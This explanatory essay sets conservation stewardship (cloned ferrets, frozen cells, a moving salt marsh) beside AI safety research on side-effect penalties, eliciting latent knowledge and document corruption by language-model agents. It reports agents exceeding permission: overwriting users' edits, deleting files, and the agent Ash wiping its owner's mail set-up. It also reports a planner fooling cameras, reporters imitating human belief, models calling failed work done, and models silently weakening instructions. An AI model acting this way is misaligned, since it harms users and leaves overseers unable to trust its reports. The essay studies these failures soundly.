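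About 31,800 years ago, ground squirrels in north-eastern Siberia filled their burrows with fruits and seeds, which then froze and never thawed. Levy's *Wild Flower Blooms Again After 30,000 Years on Ice* describes how Russian scientists grew a campion from this material, a result they announced in 2012. The seeds began to germinate but then died, so the team cultured tissue from the placenta, the part of the fruit that bears the seeds. The tissue produced shoots, which grew into plants that flowered and set fertile seed.

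The team called the plant *Silene stenophylla*, the narrow-leafed campion, and so does Odenbaugh when he uses it to argue that a dormant species is not extinct. But in *Molecular taxonomic identification of a Silene plant*, Kramina, Iakovenko and colleagues (2021) compared its DNA with that of museum specimens and found that it belongs to a different group, around *Silene linnaeana*. Other botanists had already suspected this from the photographs. The mistake did little harm because both kinds of campion still grow in Siberia, but a steward that relied on a wrong label to restock a hillside could do more harm by planting the wrong species.

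In 1967 researchers reported growing Arctic lupins from 10,000-year-old seeds, but later dating showed that the seeds were modern and had got into the burrow where they were found.

The revived campion had lost its original habitat, the mammoth steppe. This cold, dry grassland vanished about 13,000 years ago and has no modern counterpart.

### The bucardo and the ferret

The bucardo was a wild goat of the Pyrenees. In 1999 Spanish scientists took skin cells from the last one, a female, and froze them. She died in January 2000. *First birth of an animal from an extinct subspecies* (Folch and colleagues, 2009) describes two attempts to clone her using eggs from domestic goats. The team made 439 embryos and transferred 208 of them to 57 surrogate mothers, either Spanish ibex or ibex-goat crosses. Seven became pregnant, and one carried a kid to term in 2003. It died within minutes of lung defects.

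Even a healthy cloned kid would not have solved the problem. In *The Arguments against Cloning the Pyrenean Wild Goat*, García-González and Margalida (2014) point out that all the tissue came from one old, infertile and inbred female, so any further clones would also have been female. More than 100 wild goats of a related subspecies were thriving 20 kilometres from where the last bucardo had lived, and García-González and Margalida thought helping those goats would be cheaper and more promising.

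The black-footed ferret, which hunts prairie dogs in North America, shows what frozen cells can do when some of the species is still alive. Biologists thought it was extinct until 1981, when a ranch dog in Wyoming brought home a dead one. They then found a colony of about 120, but disease nearly destroyed it in 1985. According to *A ranch dog in Wyoming brought home a dead animal in 1981* (2026), eighteen ferrets entered the captive breeding programme, and only seven left descendants.

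A female called Willa was not among the seven. She died in 1988, eight years before the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. The Frozen Zoo, a collection of living cells in San Diego, nevertheless received her tissue. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2024) reports that her samples have three times as many unique genetic variations as the average in the current population.

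Willa's first clone, Elizabeth Ann, was born in December 2020 but could not breed because of a problem with her womb, which the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service does not blame on cloning. Two more clones, Noreen and Antonia, followed in 2023. Antonia had two kits that survived in 2024, and by the summer of 2025 the clones and those kits had produced four more litters, with twelve young in all, according to the Service's *A New Generation Begins*. Elizabeth Ann and Noreen have since died. Revive & Restore's *Five Years Later* reports that fifteen ferrets in the breeding population carry Willa's genes.

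Domestic ferrets supplied the eggs and wombs, so the clones have domestic ferret mitochondria. Only mothers pass these on, so keepers could get rid of them by breeding from Antonia's sons. The kits already had mates of their own species and keepers with more than thirty years' experience of breeding them, whereas the bucardo team had no herd for its clone to join.

Cloning is still unreliable. Novak, Brand and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Conservation Cloning*, put the usual success rate at 1% to 3% of transferred embryos or less. They found that conservation cloning had produced live births in 15 kinds of animal, all mammals, and had failed in another 14. They blame the slow progress mostly on a lack of money. Several of them have a stake in the method because they work for Revive & Restore, which helped clone the ferrets, but the ferret litters are good evidence that it can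 work.

### Is a frozen species extinct?

Novak thinks that living cells in a freezer change the bucardo's status. He argues that every organism is a single cell at some stage, so a frozen fertilised egg is already an individual of its species. If all the adults died, the species could return from such eggs. Cloning allows some other cells to develop into animals too, so he counts those cells as individuals. On this view, the bucardo population consists of several million frozen cells, although no goats are alive.

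He calls such a species "evolutionarily torpid". It has stopped reproducing, and therefore evolving, but it has not ended. He would apply the term when a species can no longer reproduce without help but usable cells remain. That would include the bucardo and the northern white rhinoceros, which had two living animals and frozen cells from a dozen genetic lineages when he wrote.

The step from fertilised eggs to skin cells is weak, because a fertilised egg needs only a womb to develop, while a skin cell must first be combined with another animal's egg. If every cell that scientists could clone were an individual, the last bucardo would have been a population of billions while she was still alive. Novak uses the label only once the animals can't breed unaided, but the bucardo's death doesn't explain why her skin cells should start to count as individual goats.

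His category is useful even without that claim. Scientists can attempt things with living bucardo cells that they can't attempt with a dodo's bones, so a steward should know whether it has living cells or only dead remains. It should also know how many animals the cells came from, since one animal's genome can't restore a whole population's genetic variety.

Odenbaugh considers the objection that extinction becomes trivial if any lost species might return. In that case, nobody could ever declare a species extinct, and every extinction would seem temporary. He replies that scientists can't recover information from DNA after about 1.5 million years, so at least the species that vanished longer ago than that are gone for good.

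That saves the concept but gives a steward little guidance, since a species that died out tomorrow would not reach that limit for more than a million years. Novak's own standard is stricter because it requires living cells, which rules out species known only from bones and skins. A torpid species can also become extinct later if a freezer breaks down or its owner stops paying for it. Novak presents torpor as a class of endangerment, and a steward that uses the word should treat it as an emergency.

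### What captivity changes

Captivity preserves some of what a freezer can't, because the animals go on living and breeding. Mothers can raise their young, and keepers can see whether the animals are healthy. Novak regards the return of captive-bred ferrets and California condors to the wild as a true recovery of both, because their lines of descent never broke. He argues that if human influence on their bodies and behaviour made them a new kind of animal, conservationists would have to say the same of hundreds of species they have saved.

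He is right about descent, but captivity changes a species in other ways. Populations adapt to wherever they breed, so a ferret that does well in a cage may have more young than one that would have hunted well. Keepers also choose the pairs. The species loses its range, and with it the differences between local populations. South Dakota had its own ferrets until the 1970s, but all the ferrets released since then come from the Wyoming colony.

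Small groups also lose genetic variety by chance, which geneticists call drift. A standard estimate of the share they keep is:

share kept = (1 − 1 ÷ 2N)ᵗ

Here N is the effective number of breeding animals and t is the number of generations. The measure of variety is how often an animal inherits two different versions of a gene. With an N of 50, a captive group would keep 99% of its variety after one generation and about 74% after thirty.

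Frozen cells don't undergo genetic drift, so keepers can use them to slow the loss of genetic variation in a living population. *A Road Map for 21st Century Genetic Restoration* reports that about 140 ferrets have been born through artificial insemination, eight of them from sperm frozen for 10 to 20 years. But frozen cells don't adapt. If a disease spreads through the prairie for a century, the wild animals that survive may pass on some resistance, and animals bred from cells frozen before then won't have inherited it.

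### Insurance and excuses

Whether storage counts as preservation depends on what the steward was told to protect. If the task is to keep an old barley's genes available to breeders, a seed bank is enough even if no farmer grows that barley, as long as someone tests the seeds and grows new ones before the old ones die. But freezing ferret cells does not fulfill an instruction to protect wild ferrets, because wild ferrets live, hunt and breed on the prairie.

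The frozen cells are insurance for the ferrets, since they can replace part of what the living population loses, as long as that population survives. The Fish and Wildlife Service says cloning does not replace its work in the wild, and in 2024 it had no plans to release Antonia or her kits. Only a few hundred ferrets live in the wild at any time, even though people have released thousands. Plague can wipe out the prairie dogs they eat, and cloning more ferrets cannot make up for that loss.

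Storage becomes an excuse when it leads a steward to protect the living animals less. De-extinction raises the same moral hazard, and García-González and Margalida think the danger is greater if the money for cloning comes out of the budget for other conservation work.

Suppose a wild population has a 5% chance of dying out in the next fifty years if wardens guard it and a 30% chance if they don't, and that scientists could restore it from frozen cells one time in five, which is generous given what happened to the bucardo. With both wardens and a freezer, the chance of permanent loss is four fifths of 5%, or 4%. If the steward dismisses the wardens because it has the freezer, the chance is four fifths of 30%, or 24%. That is nearly five times the 5% risk with wardens and no freezer. To catch this mistake, one can ask whether the steward would have made the same decision about the wardens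 if the freezer had been empty.

### Humanity as the protected species

People could also be the ones preserved. In *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, discuss the more hopeful idea that an AI might look after humanity as conservationists look after rare species. They don't expect this to happen, mainly because an AI would have strange desires of its own, and probably not this one. But they also argue that people might not like the result even if an AI did want to preserve them.

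Their evidence is how people treat nature. People campaign for pandas, but few noticed when the gastric-brooding frog died out. Some wasps and flies lay eggs inside living animals, and the larvae eat their way out. With good enough technology, many people would rather alter these parasites than keep them exactly as they are. An AI's wish to preserve humanity might likewise be mixed with its other values, and the AI might produce people who had no music or could not feel lonely.

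The ferrets support part of this. Their keepers want the species to flourish, yet they confine the animals, decide which ones mate and hope eventually to make them resistant to plague. A well-meaning steward with enough power could do the same to people. The parasites are a weaker match, because people would alter them to spare their victims. The nearest human equivalent might be an AI that changed people to spare the animals they eat. The frog is also a mixed example, since scientists later made embryos from its frozen tissue to try to bring it back.

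People differ from ferrets in two larger ways. First, conservationists mostly care about the ferret as a species and accept the deaths of individual ferrets, whereas people care about their own lives and the lives of people they know. An AI that let everyone die but kept ten thousand frozen embryos could call humanity dormant, but the survival of the species would be no comfort to anyone alive today. Second, people can say what they would refuse. An AI could ask them, and it would probably already know most of the answers from what they have written.

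That knowledge would help a steward that followed orders to respect people's wishes, but it would not restrain an AI that wanted to preserve humanity for its own reasons, which is the case Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. They conclude that developers would have to make an AI that cares specifically about people leading flourishing lives. A general urge to preserve things would not be enough, because a person in a comfortable enclosure, with a keeper choosing their partner, is still a living member of the species.

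## Penalties for change: how an AI can protect a thing by stopping it

A freezer stops change inside a tank. A steward can also stop change outdoors, as the one that walled off the salt marsh did. Few officials would order such a wall, but a well-known idea from AI safety research could lead a steward to build one anyway. The idea is to penalize an AI system whenever the world departs from some reference condition.

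Researchers developed penalties for change to solve a different problem. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a number its designers define. If they reward a robot only for crossing a room quickly, and a vase stands in the shortest path, the robot has no reason to walk around it. The designers could subtract points for broken vases, but they can't list everything a robot might break. A general penalty for changing things would also cover whatever they forgot.

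Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this total at each step:

total reward = r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for the task, sₜ is the state of the world at step t, and aₜ is the agent's action. The baseline, s′, is the state the designers compare with the actual one. The function d measures how far apart the two are, and β sets how much the difference counts. A flat ban on irreversible change would stop a robot from making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. If such change is penalized instead, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the few seconds saved by walking through the vase do not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

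### Measuring what an agent has put out of reach

One simple choice for d is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues write R(x; y) for the reachability of state y from state x. If the best route from x to y takes N steps, R is γᵣ to the power N, averaged over chance events, where γᵣ is at most 1. With γᵣ at 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γᵣ at 1, d counts only permanent losses.

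The trouble with this measure, called unreachability, is that it soon hits its maximum. Once an agent has broken one vase it can't get back to the baseline, so breaking ninety-nine more costs nothing extra. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which looks at every possible state and not only the baseline:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1 ÷ |S|) · Σ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

S is the set of all possible states, |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over each state s in S. So d is the average loss, across these states, in how easily the agent can reach each one. States that have become easier to reach add nothing.

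Suppose a piece of coast can be marsh, pasture, mudflat or car park. The baseline is marsh, and a steward could turn it into any of the others. If the steward builds the car park and can't undo it, it can no longer reach the other three states, and the penalty is 0.75 with γᵣ at 1. If it turns the marsh into pasture and could turn it back, the penalty is 0 with the same γᵣ. With γᵣ at 0.99 and ten steps needed to restore the marsh, the penalty for the pasture is about 0.02, as long as the other states are no harder to reach than before.

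A related measure, attainable utility, uses a set of possible goals instead of the possible states and calculates how much the agent's ability to achieve each goal has changed.

### Two conveyor belts

The other choice is the baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues compared three:

- starting state: the world as it was when the agent began;
- inaction: the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything;
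- stepwise inaction: the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

Penalties for change have been tested in gridworlds, small computer worlds made of squares. In the Sushi experiment, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it when it arrives. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and the trip takes equally long whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way. When the penalty was based on change from the starting state, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility to measure that change knocked the dish off. Eating the meal counted as an irreversible change, so the agent could avoid the penalty by preventing the person from eating.

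Unreachability passed this test with the same baseline, but only by accident. The agent couldn't return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and couldn't influence the agent's behavior.

The Vase experiment shows how the inaction baseline can go wrong. An agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a moving belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so keeping it intact counts as a departure from the baseline, and the agent keeps losing points. Many of the agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Agents penalized only for permanent losses didn't do this, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so they had no penalty to cancel.

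In a third experiment, the agent has to push a box out of its way. The short route jams the box in a corner permanently, while a slightly longer one leaves it movable.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Relative reachability and attainable utility failed | All passed | Unreachability failed |
| Inaction | All passed | Five of eight versions failed, and one had mixed results | Unreachability failed |
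| Stepwise inaction | All passed | All passed | Unreachability failed |

Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β for each penalty in each world and kept the best, so a badly chosen β doesn't explain the failures.

Stepwise inaction did best, but it needs a correction for delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on that step. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two imagined futures. The agent takes the action in one and does nothing in the other, then stays idle in both.

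Designers also have to decide whether gains count as change. In a further experiment with the inaction baseline, agents could disable their own off switch. Agents using relative reachability or attainable utility disabled it when their penalty counted only losses, but not when it also counted gains. However, counting gains also discourages the agent from improving anything.

### SafeLife

The gridworlds had one belt or one box each. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) tried a penalty in a much busier world, based on John Conway's Game of Life. Each square is alive or dead and changes according to simple rules about its neighbours. Some levels also contain "spawners", which randomly produce new living cells. Agents earned points for building or clearing certain patterns, and the experimenters measured what else they disturbed.

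The penalty used a starting-state baseline. An agent lost a fixed amount for every cell that changed from its starting state, and got it back if the cell returned to that state. Wainwright and Eckersley chose this baseline partly because it was easy to compute, and did not expect it to work well where things changed by themselves.

Penalizing change helped a little when nothing else in the environment was changing. On one task, a moderate penalty reduced the damage to bystander patterns from 0.27 to 0.19, on a scale where 0 means no damage, but agents completed 70% of the task instead of 76%.

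When the same task included spawners, however, the mildest penalty raised the disturbance to their patterns from 0.09, about what random variation alone would produce, to 0.91. Each new living cell was a departure from the starting state, so the agents destroyed the new patterns and, where they could, the spawners. The strongest penalty reduced the disturbance to 0.11, but only because the agents almost stopped acting and completed 1% of the task. On a building task, the disturbance rose only at the strongest penalty, and by much less, so the damage depends on the agent's task.

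### Side effects in language-model agents

These agents learnt from scratch in toy worlds. Today's agents mostly run on large language models, which have learnt a good deal about vases and dinners from text. Some researchers still develop the old penalties. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility but adjusts the penalty's weight while the agent is running, to keep the rate of violations within a set limit. However, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out that for language-model agents, researchers have mostly looked for side effects when they evaluate a system.

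Something like the sushi problem has happened in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made during the task. OpenAI trained the new model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded it for leaving those edits alone. In both cases, an agent treats another person's legitimate change as something to undo, but the system card doesn't attribute this to a starting-state penalty, so the cause may be different.

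Training has not removed the problem. OpenAI scored a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 0.83 out of 1 for not overwriting users' changes, slightly below its predecessor's 0.88. When the models also had to complete the task correctly, both scored 0.44. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 accidentally wiped users' entire home directories in "a handful" of cases. OpenAI has since found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions.

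Most of the new tests compare what an agent did with what the user had allowed, not with a baseline state in the old sense. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks and counted every change outside each task's permission, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings when the user wanted to cancel one. Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% also included an unauthorised change. Many of these came from ambiguous requests, where the right response was to ask. On clear requests the figure was 4.1%. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are no longer the newest, so current rates may differ.

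A test based on permission handles both conveyor belt cases quite well. Nobody authorised the agent to touch the sushi, and putting the vase back wasn't part of the job. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test for coding agents, also handles the omelette case. It counts an effect as unintended only if a careful and competent agent could have finished the task without it, so a broken vase counts but the eggs broken for the omelette don't.

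Agents are much less likely to overstep when someone tells them what they may do. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave harmless jobs to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It never overstepped when the prompt listed what the user had consented to, but it did in 17.1% of runs when they removed only that list. In one scenario, an agent asked to tidy a folder deleted the only copy of some passwords along with the rubbish. A short order such as "protect this marsh" is closer to the prompt without the list.

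Making agents ask first also helps, but they achieve fewer of their goals. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a rule that agents must confirm changes cut unauthorised ones by 52% to 71% for three models, but lowered the share of goals they achieved by 13 to 17 percentage points. An agent that always asked and never acted would cause no side effects, much like the SafeLife agents that hardly moved.

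Some of the damage comes from agents that were asked to keep something. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and found cases in which users asked an agent to archive files and it deleted them.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Ash that tried to protect a secret by wiping its own mail set-up. A researcher who was not Ash's owner emailed it a made-up password, asked it to keep the secret, and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After she pressed it, it proposed what it called a "nuclear" option, and it wiped the set-up after checking with her but not with its owner. The owner couldn't use the mail system until he reinstalled it by hand, and the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

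A penalty for lost options might well have helped here. Ash removed many options by wiping the mail set-up, whereas suggesting that the researcher change her password would have removed almost none. This old idea works best when, as here, the agent has a small job to do and everything around it should stay roughly as it is.

### A marsh that moves inland

A steward's position is different because the thing it protects is supposed to change. As the sea rises, a salt marsh can survive by moving inland. The water drowns its seaward edge while marsh plants spread over the land behind it.

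Suppose a 30-hectare marsh moves inland by 10 hectares every twenty years. After sixty years, the sea has covered all the original ground, and a marsh of the same size is growing on former pasture. If the steward loses one point for each hectare that differs from the first day, much as the SafeLife agents did for each cell, it loses 30 points for the drowned ground and 30 for the new marsh. If it instead builds a wall that holds back the sea and keeps every plant in place, it loses none, so the starting-state baseline favors building the wall.

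If the steward can't afford a wall, it can still pull up every marsh seedling on the pasture. It then loses only 30 points, and after sixty years there is no marsh. Ecologists also compare sites with a past reference state, but they do so to measure loss, which doesn't require rewarding a steward for staying close to that state.

The inaction baseline avoids this mistake. The marsh would have moved inland without the steward, so the steward incurs no penalty for the move. But the baseline also includes whatever other people would have done. If a farmer is about to build an embankment to keep salt water off the pasture, the marsh will drown between the embankment and the sea. The steward incurs no penalty for letting this happen, because it would have happened without the steward too. If the steward persuades the farmer to leave a gap, the coast departs from the baseline, and any version of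 the penalty that counts gains will penalize the steward for the surviving marsh. If the authority gives a one-time reward for the gap, the steward could even earn it and then help the farmer close the gap, as the agents did with the vase.

With stepwise inaction, the steward has no such reason to undo its own work. The weakness is that the penalty depends on what counts as doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. An agent at the wheel would lose no points for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley worry that such an agent might take its hands off the wheel. Similarly, the steward might control a tide gate that stays shut unless the steward sends a signal. Sending no signal counts as doing nothing, so the steward could let the marsh dry out without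 losing points.

Relative reachability also doesn't distinguish an original from an exact copy. A state in these models describes what is where, so if contractors dig up a marsh and later rebuild it exactly on the same spot, the world returns to the same state. The mining company in Elliot's example, which promised to restore the dunes perfectly, would incur no lasting penalty if it kept its promise. A more capable steward can rebuild more things, so it would have less reason to avoid destroying them. Designers could add each site's history to the description, but then every action would be irreversible, even picking up litter, because nobody can remove an action from the history.

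None of this is a fair complaint about the original research, because Krakovna and colleagues wanted to stop an agent with some other job from causing needless damage, and they did not claim to have solved even that problem completely. They also suggest giving more weight to states that people care more about keeping within reach, and learning the weights from human feedback. A steward's designers could give a lot of weight to states in which a living marsh exists anywhere on that stretch of coast, and little to the exact position of its edge.

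To choose those weights, the designers would already need a rule for telling which changes belong to the marsh's own development and which amount to losing it. The penalty can't supply that rule, because it only measures how much has changed. Even with good weights, an inaction baseline would give the steward no reason to stop the farmer. The designers would also have to reward the steward for the marsh's survival, and they would need the same rule to judge whether it had survived. An ecologist might say that the marsh may move wherever the tide can carry its mud and seeds, and that it is lost where something shuts out the tide. By that rule, the farmer's embankment and the steward's wall both threaten the marsh, and the seedlings on the pasture count as part of it.

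## Checks and records: substitutes that pass and errors that accumulate

Even with a good rule for deciding when a marsh is lost, someone has to check whether the tide still reaches it. The authority might rely on a tide gauge and a camera. A steward trained to produce good readings could keep the gauge wet with a pump while the marsh behind it dried out. AI safety researchers usually illustrate this problem with a diamond instead of a marsh.

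### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI system operates to protect a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would show next. Another part searches through many action sequences for one whose predicted video people would rate highly. The owner can't follow everything the machinery does, so she judges each plan by its predicted video.

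Searching for a plan that leads to a good camera picture might stop some very clever thieves. But a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, or puts a picture of it in front of the camera, gets the same rating as one that keeps it safe. The search could pick such a plan without any intent to deceive, because it selects only for a good picture.

More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to have many independent sensors. But they don't want to depend on sensors, because a sophisticated enough plan might fool all of them, and the owner would have to keep adding more to protect the diamond from the AI guarding it.

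They would rather ask the AI. If the predictor correctly predicts a false picture, it must in some sense contain the information that the picture will be false. They call this latent knowledge and consider training an additional part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The owner could train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer.

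But two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. The direct translator puts the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when a plan would fool people, which is when the owner needs the truth. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the simulator scores better because it repeats them.

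Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to make training favour the translator. One was to penalise complicated reporters, since a dictionary from the AI's concepts to human ones might be simpler than a whole model of how people think. But if the AI's picture of the world is large enough, the dictionary could be the more complicated of the two. They also considered comparing answers across similar cases. A reporter that mentions tampering only when people can see it would look suspicious, but a more capable one might learn to keep its answers consistent.

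In 2021 they hoped for significant progress within a year. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that one natural approach, training an agent using only feedback on its behaviour, can't guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is always correct during training. If the people giving feedback would be wrong about some case outside the training, the agent may have learned to predict their verdicts instead. If they make mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every sufficiently capable agent will end up predicting their verdicts.

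The theorem doesn't show that such training always fails, and it doesn't rule out methods that look inside the model. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes one attempt at such a method. It aims to detect when the model reaches its prediction in an unusual way, and so to tell whether the model predicts that the diamond will stay or only that it will seem to stay. Friedl and colleagues make the problem precise but don't offer a solution.

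### A perfect replica

The fake in the vault works because it looks like a diamond but isn't one. A check that covers only what is in the vault now can also miss how it got there. Suppose the steward sells the diamond and replaces it with a synthetic one that matches it atom for atom. The camera correctly shows a diamond, and a completely honest reporter, asked whether there is a diamond on the pedestal, says yes.

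Any test of an object depends on its present state, so two objects in exactly the same state will give the same result on every test, however good the instrument is. That doesn't matter to an owner who wants a diamond of a certain quality, but it does if she wants her grandmother's diamond. An identical substitute would differ from that diamond only in its history, as perfectly restored dunes differ from the original ones in Elliot's example.

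She could ask the reporter about the past, but the predictor may not have kept that information. Its job is to predict what the camera will show, and the swap doesn't affect any picture taken after it is over.

She therefore needs a custody record of where the diamond has been and who has handled it since she gave the order. The record can't have gaps, because if the two diamonds spend a minute together in a bag while nobody is watching, no later examination can show which is which.

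The steward also shouldn't be the only one to keep the record. Engineers can put into each new entry a short code calculated from the previous entry. If outsiders hold copies of the latest code, nobody can quietly rewrite an earlier entry. The steward can still write a false entry, so the owner also needs witnesses or sensors that the steward doesn't control. Even then, the first gap remains, because a steward that could fool the cameras might also fool the witnesses.

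In practice, substitutes are seldom perfect, and tests of their present state often detect them. Dating showed that the lupin seeds from the Arctic burrow were modern, and a DNA comparison corrected the identification of the campion from the permafrost. Replacing a whole marsh in secret would also be hard, because satellite images and contractors' invoices would reveal the work. Seeds and frozen cells are much easier to swap. As stewards get better at making replicas, tests will reveal less and records will matter more, but those records need to begin before anyone suspects a substitution.

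### When the AI's picture of the world changes

The direct translator depends on a match between human concepts and the AI's. A person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault or in a robber's bag. The predictor might only represent what is at each point in space, so the translator would have to search the points inside the vault for a diamond. Christiano and colleagues call the task of finding such matches ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of things and properties that a model of the world contains.

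They worry most about models whose inner workings don't resemble anything people would recognise as a concept. The proof by Friedl and colleagues does not cover this problem, because it assumes the people and the agent describe the world with the same variables.

A match can also break down after someone has found it. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, and its new model may not include atoms. The goal no longer has a clear meaning in the agent's model, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis.

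His suggested repair is to translate each state of the new model back into the old one. If U(o) is the value of an old state o, and φ(o | s) is the probability that the new state s translates to o, then:

value of s = Σ φ(o | s) · U(o)

The sum is over all the old states. A program finds φ by searching for translations between the two models that let each predict the other as accurately as possible.

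De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that there are five positions. The best translation he found matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and divided the new middle position about equally between the two old middle ones. The agent therefore still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

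The translation is more awkward when the goal is in the middle of the corridor. If the agent's goal had been the second position from the left, the translation would give the second position in the longer corridor a value of 1 and the third a value of about 0.5. That 0.5 is only a by-product of matching the models, since nobody decided that the third position was half as good. De Blanc himself calls the method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models.

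Biologists cause a milder crisis whenever they reclassify a species. Until 2021, the IUCN's Red List treated African elephants as one species, but it now assesses forest and savanna elephants separately. Suppose a steward was told some years before the split to "protect the African elephant" in a region with 9,000 savanna elephants and 1,000 forest elephants. By the time of the split, the region has 9,900 savanna elephants and 200 forest elephants, so the total has grown by 100 even though the number of forest elephants has fallen by 80%.

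| How the steward reads the old order | Change in what it counts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All African elephants count alike | Up 1%, from 10,000 to 10,100 | Success |
| The order covers the savanna elephant, which kept the scientific name | Up 10%, from 9,000 to 9,900 | Success |
| The order covers both species separately | Forest elephants down 80% | Failure |

De Blanc's method would presumably lead to the first reading, since both new species translate to the old "African elephant". That reading matches what the authority wrote but leaves out what biologists have learned since. The discovery doesn't settle which reading is right either. An authority that wanted tourists to see elephants on the plains might accept the second reading, while one that wanted to prevent extinctions would insist on the third.

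A steward built on a language model would probably have read about the split and would know what people used to mean by "African elephant", so it wouldn't be stuck like de Blanc's agent. It would still have to choose a reading. If it had recorded where each elephant lived, the authority could compare all three readings, but the total alone would not show that the forest elephants had declined.

### Twenty edits to one file

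A protected thing can also disappear through many small changes, even if no one replaces it. This is easiest to measure in documents. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026) introduced a test called DELEGATE-52 and used it to test 19 language models on files from 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

To score an edit, researchers usually need a correct answer to compare it with. Laban and colleagues avoided needing one by pairing each task with another that reverses it. In one pair, the model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then, in a new session, merges them back into one file in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the final accounts match the originals. Ten round trips make up twenty interactions.

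For each domain, a program breaks the original and final documents into parts and compares them. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score, and the tips count for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower a model's score, but changing it to 800 grams lowers it a lot.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
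| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The first three, the leading models of the time, corrupted about 25% of the content on average. Across all 19 models, the average loss was 50%. Python code was the only domain that most models could edit almost without loss. Models did worse on longer documents. After twenty interactions, GPT 5.4 scored 91% on documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 60% on documents ten times as long.

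Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly kept it but introduced errors, which a reader is less likely to notice than a deletion.

Giving the models basic tools for running code and editing files did not help. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a clarification by the researchers, describes the study as a stress test with little human checking. Commercial systems often include checks that reduce such losses.

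The models in the study are now out of date, and scores had risen quickly in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4. Newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, score 98% on a different test of 52 office tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026). But those tasks are separate, so the scores don't show what would happen to one file after twenty edits. When these models fail, it is mostly because they misread the screen, and they usually report the work as done anyway.

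*WordEval* (2026) tested editing in Microsoft Word and found 59 cases in which Claude Opus 5 produced a valid document that failed the test. Only five failed mainly because the model made a change in the wrong place or one that nobody had requested. More often, it made the requested change with the wrong setting or structure.

Some models also depart from their instructions without mentioning it. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 clear, lawful business instructions, such as writing up negotiated payment terms. Claude Opus 5.5 silently weakened or altered the request in 43% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 30%, while the other 13 models did so in about 6%. A steward's own summary is therefore a poor substitute for a record. The authority would do better to have a separate program log every change and to compare the result with the original order.

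### Steady losses, sudden losses and forgotten ones

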